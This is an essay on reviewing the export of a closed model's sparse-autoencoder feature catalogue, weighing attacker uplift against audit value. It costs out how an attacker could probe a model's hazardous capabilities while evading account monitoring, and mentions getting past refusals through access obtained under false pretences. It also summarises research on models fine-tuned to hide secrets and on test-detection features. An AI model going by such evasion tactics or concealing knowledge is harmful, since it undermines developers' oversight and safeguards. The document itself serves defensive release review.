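An attacker would learn nothing new from the broadest hazard labels, because developers now announce their models' dangerous capabilities by category. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general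 goal.

According to the announcement, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in software on which OpenAI was benchmarking it. It also built an attack that broke out of a browser's protected environment and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical designation when the model was released two days after the announcement. An attacker can therefore guess that Astra knows about browser vulnerabilities without seeing a feature with that label.

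Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, does the same for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2, which concern new ones. The model has weaknesses that limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a related model, describes CB-1 as significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making, obtaining and using known weapons.

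Some of the topics that developers block are also public, so a label such as "toxicology" adds nothing to what an attacker could already learn about the blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to cut false alarms, but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

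A label for a particular technique might add something to the announcements, which don't go into that much detail. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions, which suggests the company considers some details too sensitive to publish. The announced levels are also open to question. The outside reviewers encourage Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. But an attacker couldn't settle those doubts with a list of labels, which is much weaker evidence of the model's ability than the tests already done.

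### What it costs to test topics without a list

An attacker who wants to know which topics a model is good at can ask it. Suppose they take 200 topics from textbooks and ask 50 questions on each, at 2 cents a question:

$$200 \times 50 \times \$0.02 = \$200$$

The price is realistic for a leading model. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*. A 300-token question with a 900-token answer would cost 1.9 cents, though long reasoning would cost more. With 50 questions, the attacker could measure a score of about 50% to within 14 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, which is precise enough to separate strong topics from weak ones.

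Now suppose a catalogue lets the attacker narrow the 200 topics to 20. Testing those costs $20, so the catalogue saves $180, which is unlikely to make the difference in whether anyone can carry out a serious attack.

Even that saving depends on the labels pointing to the right topics. If the labels are unrelated to what the model can do, the model's best topic has a 10% chance of being among the 20. The attacker would save $180 but probably miss that topic. A bad catalogue can therefore make an attacker less effective, although reviewers should not count on this.

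The catalogue might still include a topic that isn't on the attacker's list, but the attacker could test 2,000 topics for $2,000, and public sources contain plenty of candidates. The frequency threshold also limits how obscure the extra topics are likely to be. For a dictionary as large as the biggest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, the threshold is roughly 830,000 mentions in 10 trillion tokens, and few topics that common will be missing from every textbook.

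This argument doesn't hold for a dictionary trained on specialised text, such as virology papers. Its catalogue could give an attacker far more new ideas than a general one of the same size.

### When the list would be worth more

The $200 estimate assumes that the model answers every question, that nobody is monitoring the queries and that the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one. None of these assumptions is reliable for hazardous topics.

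Refusals make testing more expensive. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model refused 91.5% of the attacker's questions and a refusal cost as much as an answer, collecting 10,000 answers would take about 118,000 questions and cost about $2,350. That is still a modest sum, but the answers might be a misleading sample, since the model would be more likely to answer the harmless questions.

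On some services, the attacker can't test the model directly on most of the relevant tasks. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Scores on those tasks would measure Opus 4.8, so a catalogue for Opus 5.5 could contain information that the attacker couldn't get by asking.

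However, the refusals that make the list a better guide than testing also stop the attacker from using what they learn. Someone who knows that a model is strong on a topic gains little if it refuses to discuss that topic with them. The list is most useful to someone who expects to get past the refusals later, for instance by obtaining approved access under false pretences.

Monitoring probably matters more than price. Suppose the developer bans each account after 100 suspicious questions, and each question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an investigation. The table shows what the attacker gains by testing fewer topics.

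| Topics tested | Questions | Fees | Accounts needed | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10,000 | $200 | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,000 | $20 | 10 | 63% |
| 5 | 250 | $5 | 3 | 22% |

The last column assumes that the questions are independent:

$$1 - 0.999^{250} \approx 0.22$$

On these figures, a reliable list would be valuable because it would let the attacker ask fewer questions. Real monitoring may favour the developer more than the figures suggest, since suspicion can build up. For example, OpenAI refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so an attacker who asked many suspicious questions could find the model less and less helpful.

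Expert time is the largest expense. If an expert has to spend two minutes checking each answer, 10,000 answers take about 333 hours, which costs about $50,000 at $150 an hour. A list that cut the work to a tenth would save $45,000, or 250 times the saving in fees. Experts willing to help with a crime are also hard to find, however much the attacker pays.

But someone who can't judge the answers would probably also need an expert to carry out the plan, and a list of labels doesn't provide one. So the list should help a group with one overworked specialist more than it helps a lone beginner. A reviewer who considers only the beginner may underestimate the uplift.

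### Feature labels compared with questioning

In the closest experiment, reported in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models to use a secret but deny knowing it. Some gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. One followed a coded instruction without revealing what it meant. Others answered as if the user were a man, or a woman, while claiming not to know the user's gender.

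A smaller language model acted as auditor. Given the type of secret to look for, it had to guess the secret from a conversation, with or without help from another method. In ordinary conversations, the labels of active SAE features improved its guesses in most cases. As a control, the researchers gave it the same kind of information from the original models, which hadn't learned the secrets. This information didn't help, except slightly with the coded instruction, and sometimes it misled the auditor.

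The control matters for a catalogue because the researchers used published dictionaries made for the original models. The useful evidence came from the activity recorded on the altered model rather than from the labels, as it did with the fourteen planted behaviours.

In a harder test, the prompts asked for the secret outright, and the models often refused. The best methods used only text, without looking inside the model, and let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. Feature-based methods were less effective than these on the same two secrets, but still did better than the conversation alone. No method worked well on the secret word.

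Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without the secret being active in its internal state, so internal methods often have nothing to find. They also found that individual words read from that state helped the auditor more than feature labels did, because the labels were broader and varied in quality.

The internal methods looked better in an earlier draft because the researchers had trained some of the models only on material related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces. When they later mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples, the internal methods became less effective on the secret word.

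These results suggest that an attacker who can question a model gains little from also having its feature labels. But the secrets were simple and harmless, each model learned its secret in a single round of fine-tuning, and some of the text-based methods need more control over a conversation than an ordinary chat website allows. The auditor was a small language model, which may use labels less well than a determined person would.

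### A trial with and without the catalogue

No published study seems to have compared how well people playing attackers do the same task with and without a feature catalogue. Until one does, any estimate of how much the catalogue would help an attacker is an informed guess.

According to Kapoor and colleagues, two biosecurity studies from 2024 compared access to a language model with access to the internet alone, and found that the model didn't significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack. Models have improved too much since then for that result to apply today, but the same comparison would work for a catalogue.

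The trial should use a harmless subject, such as repairing invented machines. The owner would train a copy of the model so that it has good knowledge of 20 of 200 repair topics and poor knowledge of the rest. The owner would also train it to refuse questions on all 200 topics about as often as the real model refuses hazardous questions. Each topic should appear in the training text about as often as a real hazardous topic does, or the dictionary could have too many features for the invented subject. The enclave team would then build a catalogue in the usual way.

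The organizers would randomly divide the participants into three groups. Everyone could question the model and use a reference book on the machines. One group would have nothing else, another would also have the catalogue, and the third would have a decoy catalogue that pointed to topics the model knew poorly. Comparing the last two groups would show whether an advantage came from the information in the labels or from having a list to work through.

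Before opening any file, each participant would list the topics they planned to try. The organizers could then count each participant's successes on topics that weren't on their list, which would test the worry about unexpected ideas. Success should mean completing a practical repair, because finding a promising label isn't an attack. Half of each group should be limited to 250 questions and the other half to 10,000, to show whether the catalogue helps more when questions are scarce.

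The number of participants depends on how small an effect the owner wants to detect. If the success rate is *p*₁ without the catalogue and *p*₂ with it, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organizers would need about 90 people per group if the rise is from 30% to 50%, but about 1,370 per group if it is from 30% to 35%. To compare the effect separately under each question limit, they would need at least that many people in each half.

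The owner should decide in advance how much uplift would be unacceptable, because no affordable trial can show that the uplift is zero. A cheap pilot could use AI agents instead of people and run thousands of times, though agents might not search a catalogue as people do. Testing vectors would require a separate trial in which every participant also had the model's weights.

### The debate on publishing interpretability research

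Some researchers doubt that interpretability findings should always be public, even when they don't describe a particular closed model. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether publication could speed up the development of powerful AI more than it helps make AI safe. They worry mainly about other developers, not attackers, but a catalogue could help either.

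The argument for caution is that people who understand a system can improve it more easily. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses one supposed example, a language model design called H3. In the comments, Chan replied that he knew of no capability advance credited to interpretability that had lasted as models grew. But he added that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect, so his reply doesn't justify publishing everything.

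*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the record differently, crediting sustained study of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens, with numerous fundamental improvements. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since this essay counts informal analysis of a model's internals as interpretability.

Interpretability's harmless record may also be a poor guide to its future effects. Lucius, a researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan invited to comment, thinks interpretability has produced few advances because it is still very weak. If it became good enough to make AI safe, he would expect it to help people build more powerful systems too. Neel Nanda agrees that interpretability work that is useful for safety tends to be useful for capabilities, but still considers it far better on balance than most capabilities work. He thinks trying to trace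 every indirect effect would paralyse researchers.

Supporters of openness argue that far more people work on making AI powerful than on interpreting it, so publication should help the smaller field more. One commenter added that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. James Payor replied that publicity also attracts people who want to build more capable models, and suggested recruiting through invitation-only workshops. When someone asked how research could stay within a trusted circle, he said he mostly meant a single research group, which would exclude many independent researchers.

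Hobbhahn and Chan recommend a compromise in which work with a high potential to advance capabilities goes first to a few trusted people and organizations, and the rest is made public. Stephen Casper, another invited contributor, suggests that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

The case for openness is stronger for methods than for full catalogues. Thousands of people can improve a labelling tool by using it on open models, without needing 12 million labels from a closed one. Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that a few publishing decisions probably account for most of the impact, so five harmless minor publications don't show that a major one will be harmless. Similarly, a team's record of safe exports is only weak evidence that its first export of vectors, or of a dictionary trained on hazardous text, would be safe.

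## Deciding what to release, change or withhold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire have each published only part of a large feature dictionary. A reviewer can use these releases as precedents for approving a request in a changed form instead of refusing it.

### What developers have published

In their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues took their example texts from public collections instead of Anthropic's internal training data. For reasons of safety and competition, they also simplified the tokenizer, kept the model's size secret and left the units off some plots.

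A published appendix lists 14 features under weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks, with their labels and feature numbers. One label is "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons", and most of the others are about as broad. The appendix has about 90 entries in total, few enough for a person to read every one before publication.

OpenAI published a smaller part of a dictionary for GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE trained on the model with 16 million features, only 7% of them dead. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), doesn't list that SAE among the items released, which were the paper, the code, a set of SAEs for the much older GPT-2 small, and a website for viewing features of both models.

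The website covered only 65,536 of the GPT-4 features, about 0.4%. It showed their activity on The Pile "instead of our internal training dataset", according to a note on the site that Willison quotes in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. OpenAI used a version of The Pile that omits two collections of books, two of subtitles and one of web pages for copyright reasons. Visitors mostly had to work out each feature's meaning from the texts. One feature Willison found seemed to combine divine approval, talking to a doctor about medicines and reports reaching the Admiralty.

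Goodfire, which works with Meta's open-weight Llama models, went further and removed harmful features. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a 2024 demonstration on Llama 3 8B, for which the company filtered out "a significant portion of harmful features" along with some of their example texts. In January 2025 Goodfire released complete SAEs, including the vectors, for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It says it removed about 30% of the features from the 8B SAE and 3.5% from the 70B SAE.

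Those percentages include dead features, so an outsider can't tell how many harmful ones there were. Goodfire says that most of the harm in models this small involved graphic descriptions of crime, which came from parts of the chatbot conversations used to train the SAEs. The company didn't think publishing the SAEs would meaningfully affect the risk from biological weapons, because the models weren't capable enough.

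Goodfire's download page, *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, says that the company removed toxic features and that safety researchers can ask for them. The release announcement, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, doesn't mention the removals. A researcher who had read only the announcement might fail to find a removed feature and wrongly conclude that the SAE had never learned it.

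Removing features from a public SAE also doesn't stop other people from writing alarming labels for the rest. Neuronpedia ran 10,000 prompts through the 70B model and had one of Google's smaller models label the features. The smaller model labelled one of the features Goodfire had left in "provide harmful output". That label could be wrong, or the feature could help the 70B model recognize requests it should refuse. Outsiders could label the features only because they had both the vectors and the model's weights. If the owner of a closed model exported only labels, outsiders would have neither.

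### Six changes short of refusal

The table shows how far each change reduces the four kinds of disclosure. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier checks.

| Change | Dangerous capabilities | Memorised documents | Training mix | Unreleased behaviour | Research it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release labels only | No | Mostly | Partly | No | Checking whether the labels are accurate |
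| Replace the examples with public text | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Studying features that respond mainly to private text |
| Round or omit activity counts | No | No | Partly | Partly | Measuring how common features are |
| Remove flagged features | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Safety research on those features |
| Offer a search service in the enclave | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Statistics on the whole catalogue |
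| Delay the release | No | No | Partly | Mostly | Audits while the model is in use |

Releasing labels without examples can make a false alarm worse. A newspaper that had only the label for Sonnet's biological weapons feature, for example, couldn't see that the feature's magazine-style snippets contained no instructions. The labels may still name people who appeared in the deleted snippets.

Replacing the examples is usually better. The team runs a public text collection through the model and the SAE inside the enclave, keeps the snippets that activate each feature, and has the labelling model write new labels from them. The team must discard the old labels because they may contain details from internal text. Relabelling would again cost about $2,400, plus the cost of running the text through the model.

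Finding examples of rare features takes a lot of public text. To collect 20 examples, the team needs about 240 million tokens for a feature that is active once in 12 million tokens, and about 20 billion for one that is active once in a billion. A feature that is often active on internal text but almost never on public text may respond to an unannounced product. Leaving its examples blank would draw attention to it, so the team should drop every feature with fewer than 20 public examples.

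The choice of public text matters too. Templeton and colleagues warn that their examples may not clearly show features that respond to chat, because their collections contained none of the formatted conversations used to fine-tune Claude. A public set of chatbot conversations would help. Goodfire found that training an SAE on one such set, LMSYS-Chat-1M, produced the most effective features for chat. But that set also supplied the graphic material that Goodfire later had to remove, so the team should filter replacement text.

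Rounding activity counts gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a catalogue has 400 features about dentistry, each active 500 times on average in a sample of the training text. The team rounds every count to the nearest 100. A single count can then be wrong by up to 50, but the errors largely cancel when an outsider adds up the counts. The total is 200,000, and its typical error is only

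$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{12}} \times \sqrt{400} \approx 580$$

or 0.3%. Anyone interested in the training mix cares about totals like this one. The team should leave out counts from internal text altogether and measure new ones on the replacement text, which it can publish exactly unless an earlier export used the same dictionary.

Removing flagged features deprives safety researchers of the ones they most want to study. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, which has had features removed, provided little benefit in the audits of fourteen planted behaviours, but nobody has tested whether the removal contributed to this. Goodfire offers researchers access to the removed features on request, and an owner could do the same inside the enclave.

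With a search service, outsiders send a query and receive a limited number of matching entries. The owner can log queries and close suspicious accounts, which it can't do with a downloaded file. If each search returns 100 entries, copying all 12 million would take at least 120,000 searches. At 200 searches a day, one person would need 600 days, though ten people working together could do it in 60.

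A service can also close before researchers have finished with it. Goodfire retired its demonstration website and its API in February 2026, less than a year and a half after launching the website. Studies that depend on a service cannot be repeated once it closes, so the owner should promise a minimum lifetime and keep an archived copy for checking disputed results.

Delaying release works well for an unannounced product, which stops being secret once the company announces it, but it doesn't protect a patient's diagnosis or a confidential letter. The owner should tie the delay to an event, such as the launch, and also set a latest date. Otherwise, if the company quietly cancels the product, the catalogue might never be released.

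### Rules from health-data research

Researchers who study patient records in Britain often work in trusted research environments, which resemble the enclave in the example. They can analyse the records there, but staff called output checkers read every table and graph before it leaves. Several of the checkers' rules suit a feature catalogue.

The best known is the minimum count. Many environments won't release a figure that describes fewer than ten people, although the threshold varies. The reviewer could similarly require that the snippets behind each label come from at least ten documents by at least ten people or organizations. The email-signature feature described earlier would fail, because twelve of its 20 snippets came from one employee, so at most nine people wrote them.

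Output checkers also look for dominance, where one contributor accounts for most of a total. A feature might have snippets from 30 companies, but 90% of its activity might come from one of them. Its label and activity count would then mainly describe that company, even though the feature meets the minimum count.

Readers can sometimes work out how much a team has withheld by comparing a catalogue's summary with its contents. If the summary gives 41,230 biology features but the file contains only 41,100, readers can tell that 130 were removed. The team therefore has to recalculate all summaries after making its deletions.

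A British project called SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) built software that applies such rules while researchers are still working. It marks results that break a rule and lets the researcher explain why an exception would be safe, but a person makes the final decision. This division of labour makes sense for 12 million features, because software can count the authors behind every label while people review the exceptions.

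The GRAIMATTER project covered trained machine-learning models, which are harder to check than tables. In its 2022 green paper, Jefferson, Liley and colleagues recommend assessing a model's disclosure risk before releasing it, including by simulating attacks on it. They point out that some types of model contain actual training records. A support vector machine, for instance, keeps the records closest to the boundary between two categories. A catalogue with examples from training text has a similar problem, since it stores the passages that activate each feature.

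These rules protect the people and organizations in the data, but they don't protect an owner's trade secrets or stop hazardous information from spreading. A label about a weapon could be based on 10,000 public documents by 10,000 authors and still pass every rule.

### Finishing the example request

Suppose the enclave team tells the reviewer that the 20 examples for each feature came from the owner's internal training text, and that the file also includes activity counts from that text and a list of each feature's nearest neighbours. The team agrees to use public examples, write new labels, measure new counts on public text and leave out the neighbours. This removes most of the risk of revealing training documents or the training mix, but the reviewer still has to check 12 million labels.

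The search described earlier flagged 1,680 of them, 480 correctly. At two minutes each, which is enough to read the label and about 11 snippets, a person can review the flagged labels in 56 hours:

$$\frac{1{,}680 \times 2}{60} = 56$$

Reviewing all 12 million at the same speed would take 400,000 hours, or 200 years of full-time work. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. Reviewing a billion labels at this speed would take 33 million hours.

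The reviewer could skip the 56 hours of reading flagged labels and remove every feature the search flagged. The catalogue would then lose 1,200 harmless features, only 0.01% of the total. But the search also missed 120 of the 600 hazard features. In a real case nobody would know how many it missed, and reading the flagged labels helps the reviewer estimate that number.

To make the estimate, the reviewer needs a second search that works differently, such as the one in the spot check that starts from passages about the hazard. Suppose this search finds 450 hazard features, of which the first search had already found 360. The second search therefore found 75% of the 480 that the first one found. If it also found 75% of all the hazard features, their total number is

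$$\frac{480 \times 450}{360} = 600$$

Together the two searches found 570, so about 30 are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same features. This is a risk when two people each write a list of search terms, because both will miss a feature with a vague label. A search based on activity doesn't depend on the label, but it can miss features that the chosen passages don't activate.

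Removing features leaves gaps in the numbering. If the team numbered its live features from 1 to 12 million, anyone can count the missing numbers. A gap doesn't normally reveal what the removed feature was about, but the neighbour lists of the remaining features would. If number 5,000,112 is missing, and features for vaccines, epidemics and laboratory accidents all list it as a neighbour, its subject is easy to guess.

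The team therefore has to renumber the remaining features, and it should do so in random order and keep the key in the enclave. If it only closed the gaps, someone with an earlier copy could line up the two files and see where the numbers shift. Researchers will no longer be able to match features between exports by number, so the owner should give permanent numbers to features that appear in published papers.

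Even then, nobody will have read most of the file. Most of the 30 missing labels probably wouldn't help an attacker, given the estimate of marginal uplift, but the reviewer searched only for hazards they had thought of. A smaller release would avoid much of this problem. OpenAI's website showed 0.4% of the GPT-4 features, and a random sample of about that size would suit many studies.

Suppose the team takes 60,000 features at random, or 1 in 200. One person can read all their labels in about 167 hours, at ten seconds each. If 30 hazard features remain in the catalogue after both searches, the chance that the sample contains any of them is

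$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{200}\right)^{30} \approx 0.14$$

and the person reading the labels might still notice them. The sample is large enough to measure general properties precisely. If 24% of features have some property, for instance, the sample will usually give a figure within about 0.3 percentage points of that.

A random sample won't contain most of the features that the team's findings depend on. If there are 300 of these features, a reviewer can read every label and all 20 snippets for each in about 17.5 hours. The team could take these features out of the enclave as a separate file, and other researchers could search the rest of the catalogue through a service inside it.

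### What a refusal costs

A reviewer who refuses every request will never be blamed for a leak, but the public will know less about the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors can't examine an AI system properly if they can only send it prompts. With access to its weights and internal activity, they can attack it more effectively, study how it produces its answers and test what further training brings out. With access to its documentation and training data, they can examine how the company built it and choose better tests.

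This is an argument for giving auditors access, which an enclave already provides. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors see a model's internals with little risk of a leak. They say that readers can't interpret an audit properly unless the auditors disclose what access they had and which methods they used.

Auditors also need to take some evidence out of the enclave. Suppose the enclave team reports that the model has a feature for recognizing when someone is testing it. If the owner refuses to release the label, the examples and the test results, other researchers can't check whether the feature responds to tests or just to the word "test". They would also have reason to doubt the report because SAEs trained on networks with random weights can produce features with plausible labels and good scores.

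The owner also has a conflict of interest, because it may be reviewing evidence that would embarrass it. In any written refusal, it should therefore identify which of the four disclosures it fears and which part of the file would cause it. Embarrassment is not one of the four, so it does not justify a refusal. If only the activity counts would reveal a secret, the owner has no reason to withhold the labels.

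Outside evaluators working inside the companies could examine a full catalogue without exporting it, which would remove one of the main reasons for a large export. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to embedding them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedding a few evaluators doesn't let everyone else check their conclusions, however. Their value to the public will depend partly on what they may publish and whether the company can choose or dismiss them. An evaluator could still help with export review straight away by comparing the full catalogue with the version the owner wants to release, and stating publicly whether the withheld parts contradict the audit's findings.

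A mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken approval, because the owner can always release the file later. This is a good reason to withhold a doubtful file for a time, but not permanently, since the audit loses much of its value once the company has replaced the model. Every refusal should therefore have a date by which the owner must reconsider the request.

### A one-page decision record

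The reviewer should write the record so the team can publish it alongside the exported files. The search terms, the names of unreleased products and the list of removed features stay in the enclave. The record should count dead features separately from those removed as hazardous, so readers can tell how much the owner cut. The record for the example request might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
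|---|---|
| Request | Catalogue of 12 million live features with labels and 20 examples each, without vectors |
| Purpose | To publish evidence for an audit and let others study the model's features |
| Problems found in the file | Examples and activity counts came from internal training text; the file included lists of neighbours |
| Label accuracy | Spot check completed on 400 random features and 400 search hits; results attached |
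| Dangerous capabilities | First search flagged 1,680 labels, 480 correctly; second search found 90 more hazard features; about 30 probably remain |
| Documents and personal data | Internal examples refused; public examples filtered; labels rewritten and searched for names |
| Training mix | Internal activity counts refused; new counts measured on public text |
| Unreleased behaviour | Labels searched for internal names and planned functions; features with fewer than 20 public examples dropped; no earlier export exists |
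| Approved | Random sample of 60,000 features, and 300 features on which the audit relies, all renumbered |
| Withheld | The rest of the catalogue, which approved researchers can search in the enclave for at least three years |
| Research prevented | Statistics on the full catalogue; independent work on the removed features outside the enclave |
| Remaining risk | About a 14% chance that the random sample contains a hazard feature missed by both searches, before anyone reads its labels |
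| Dead features left out | 22 million |
| Removed as hazardous | 570 |
| Signed by | The owner's reviewer and an outside evaluator |
| Next review | In six months, or earlier if a trial measures how much the catalogue helps an attacker |
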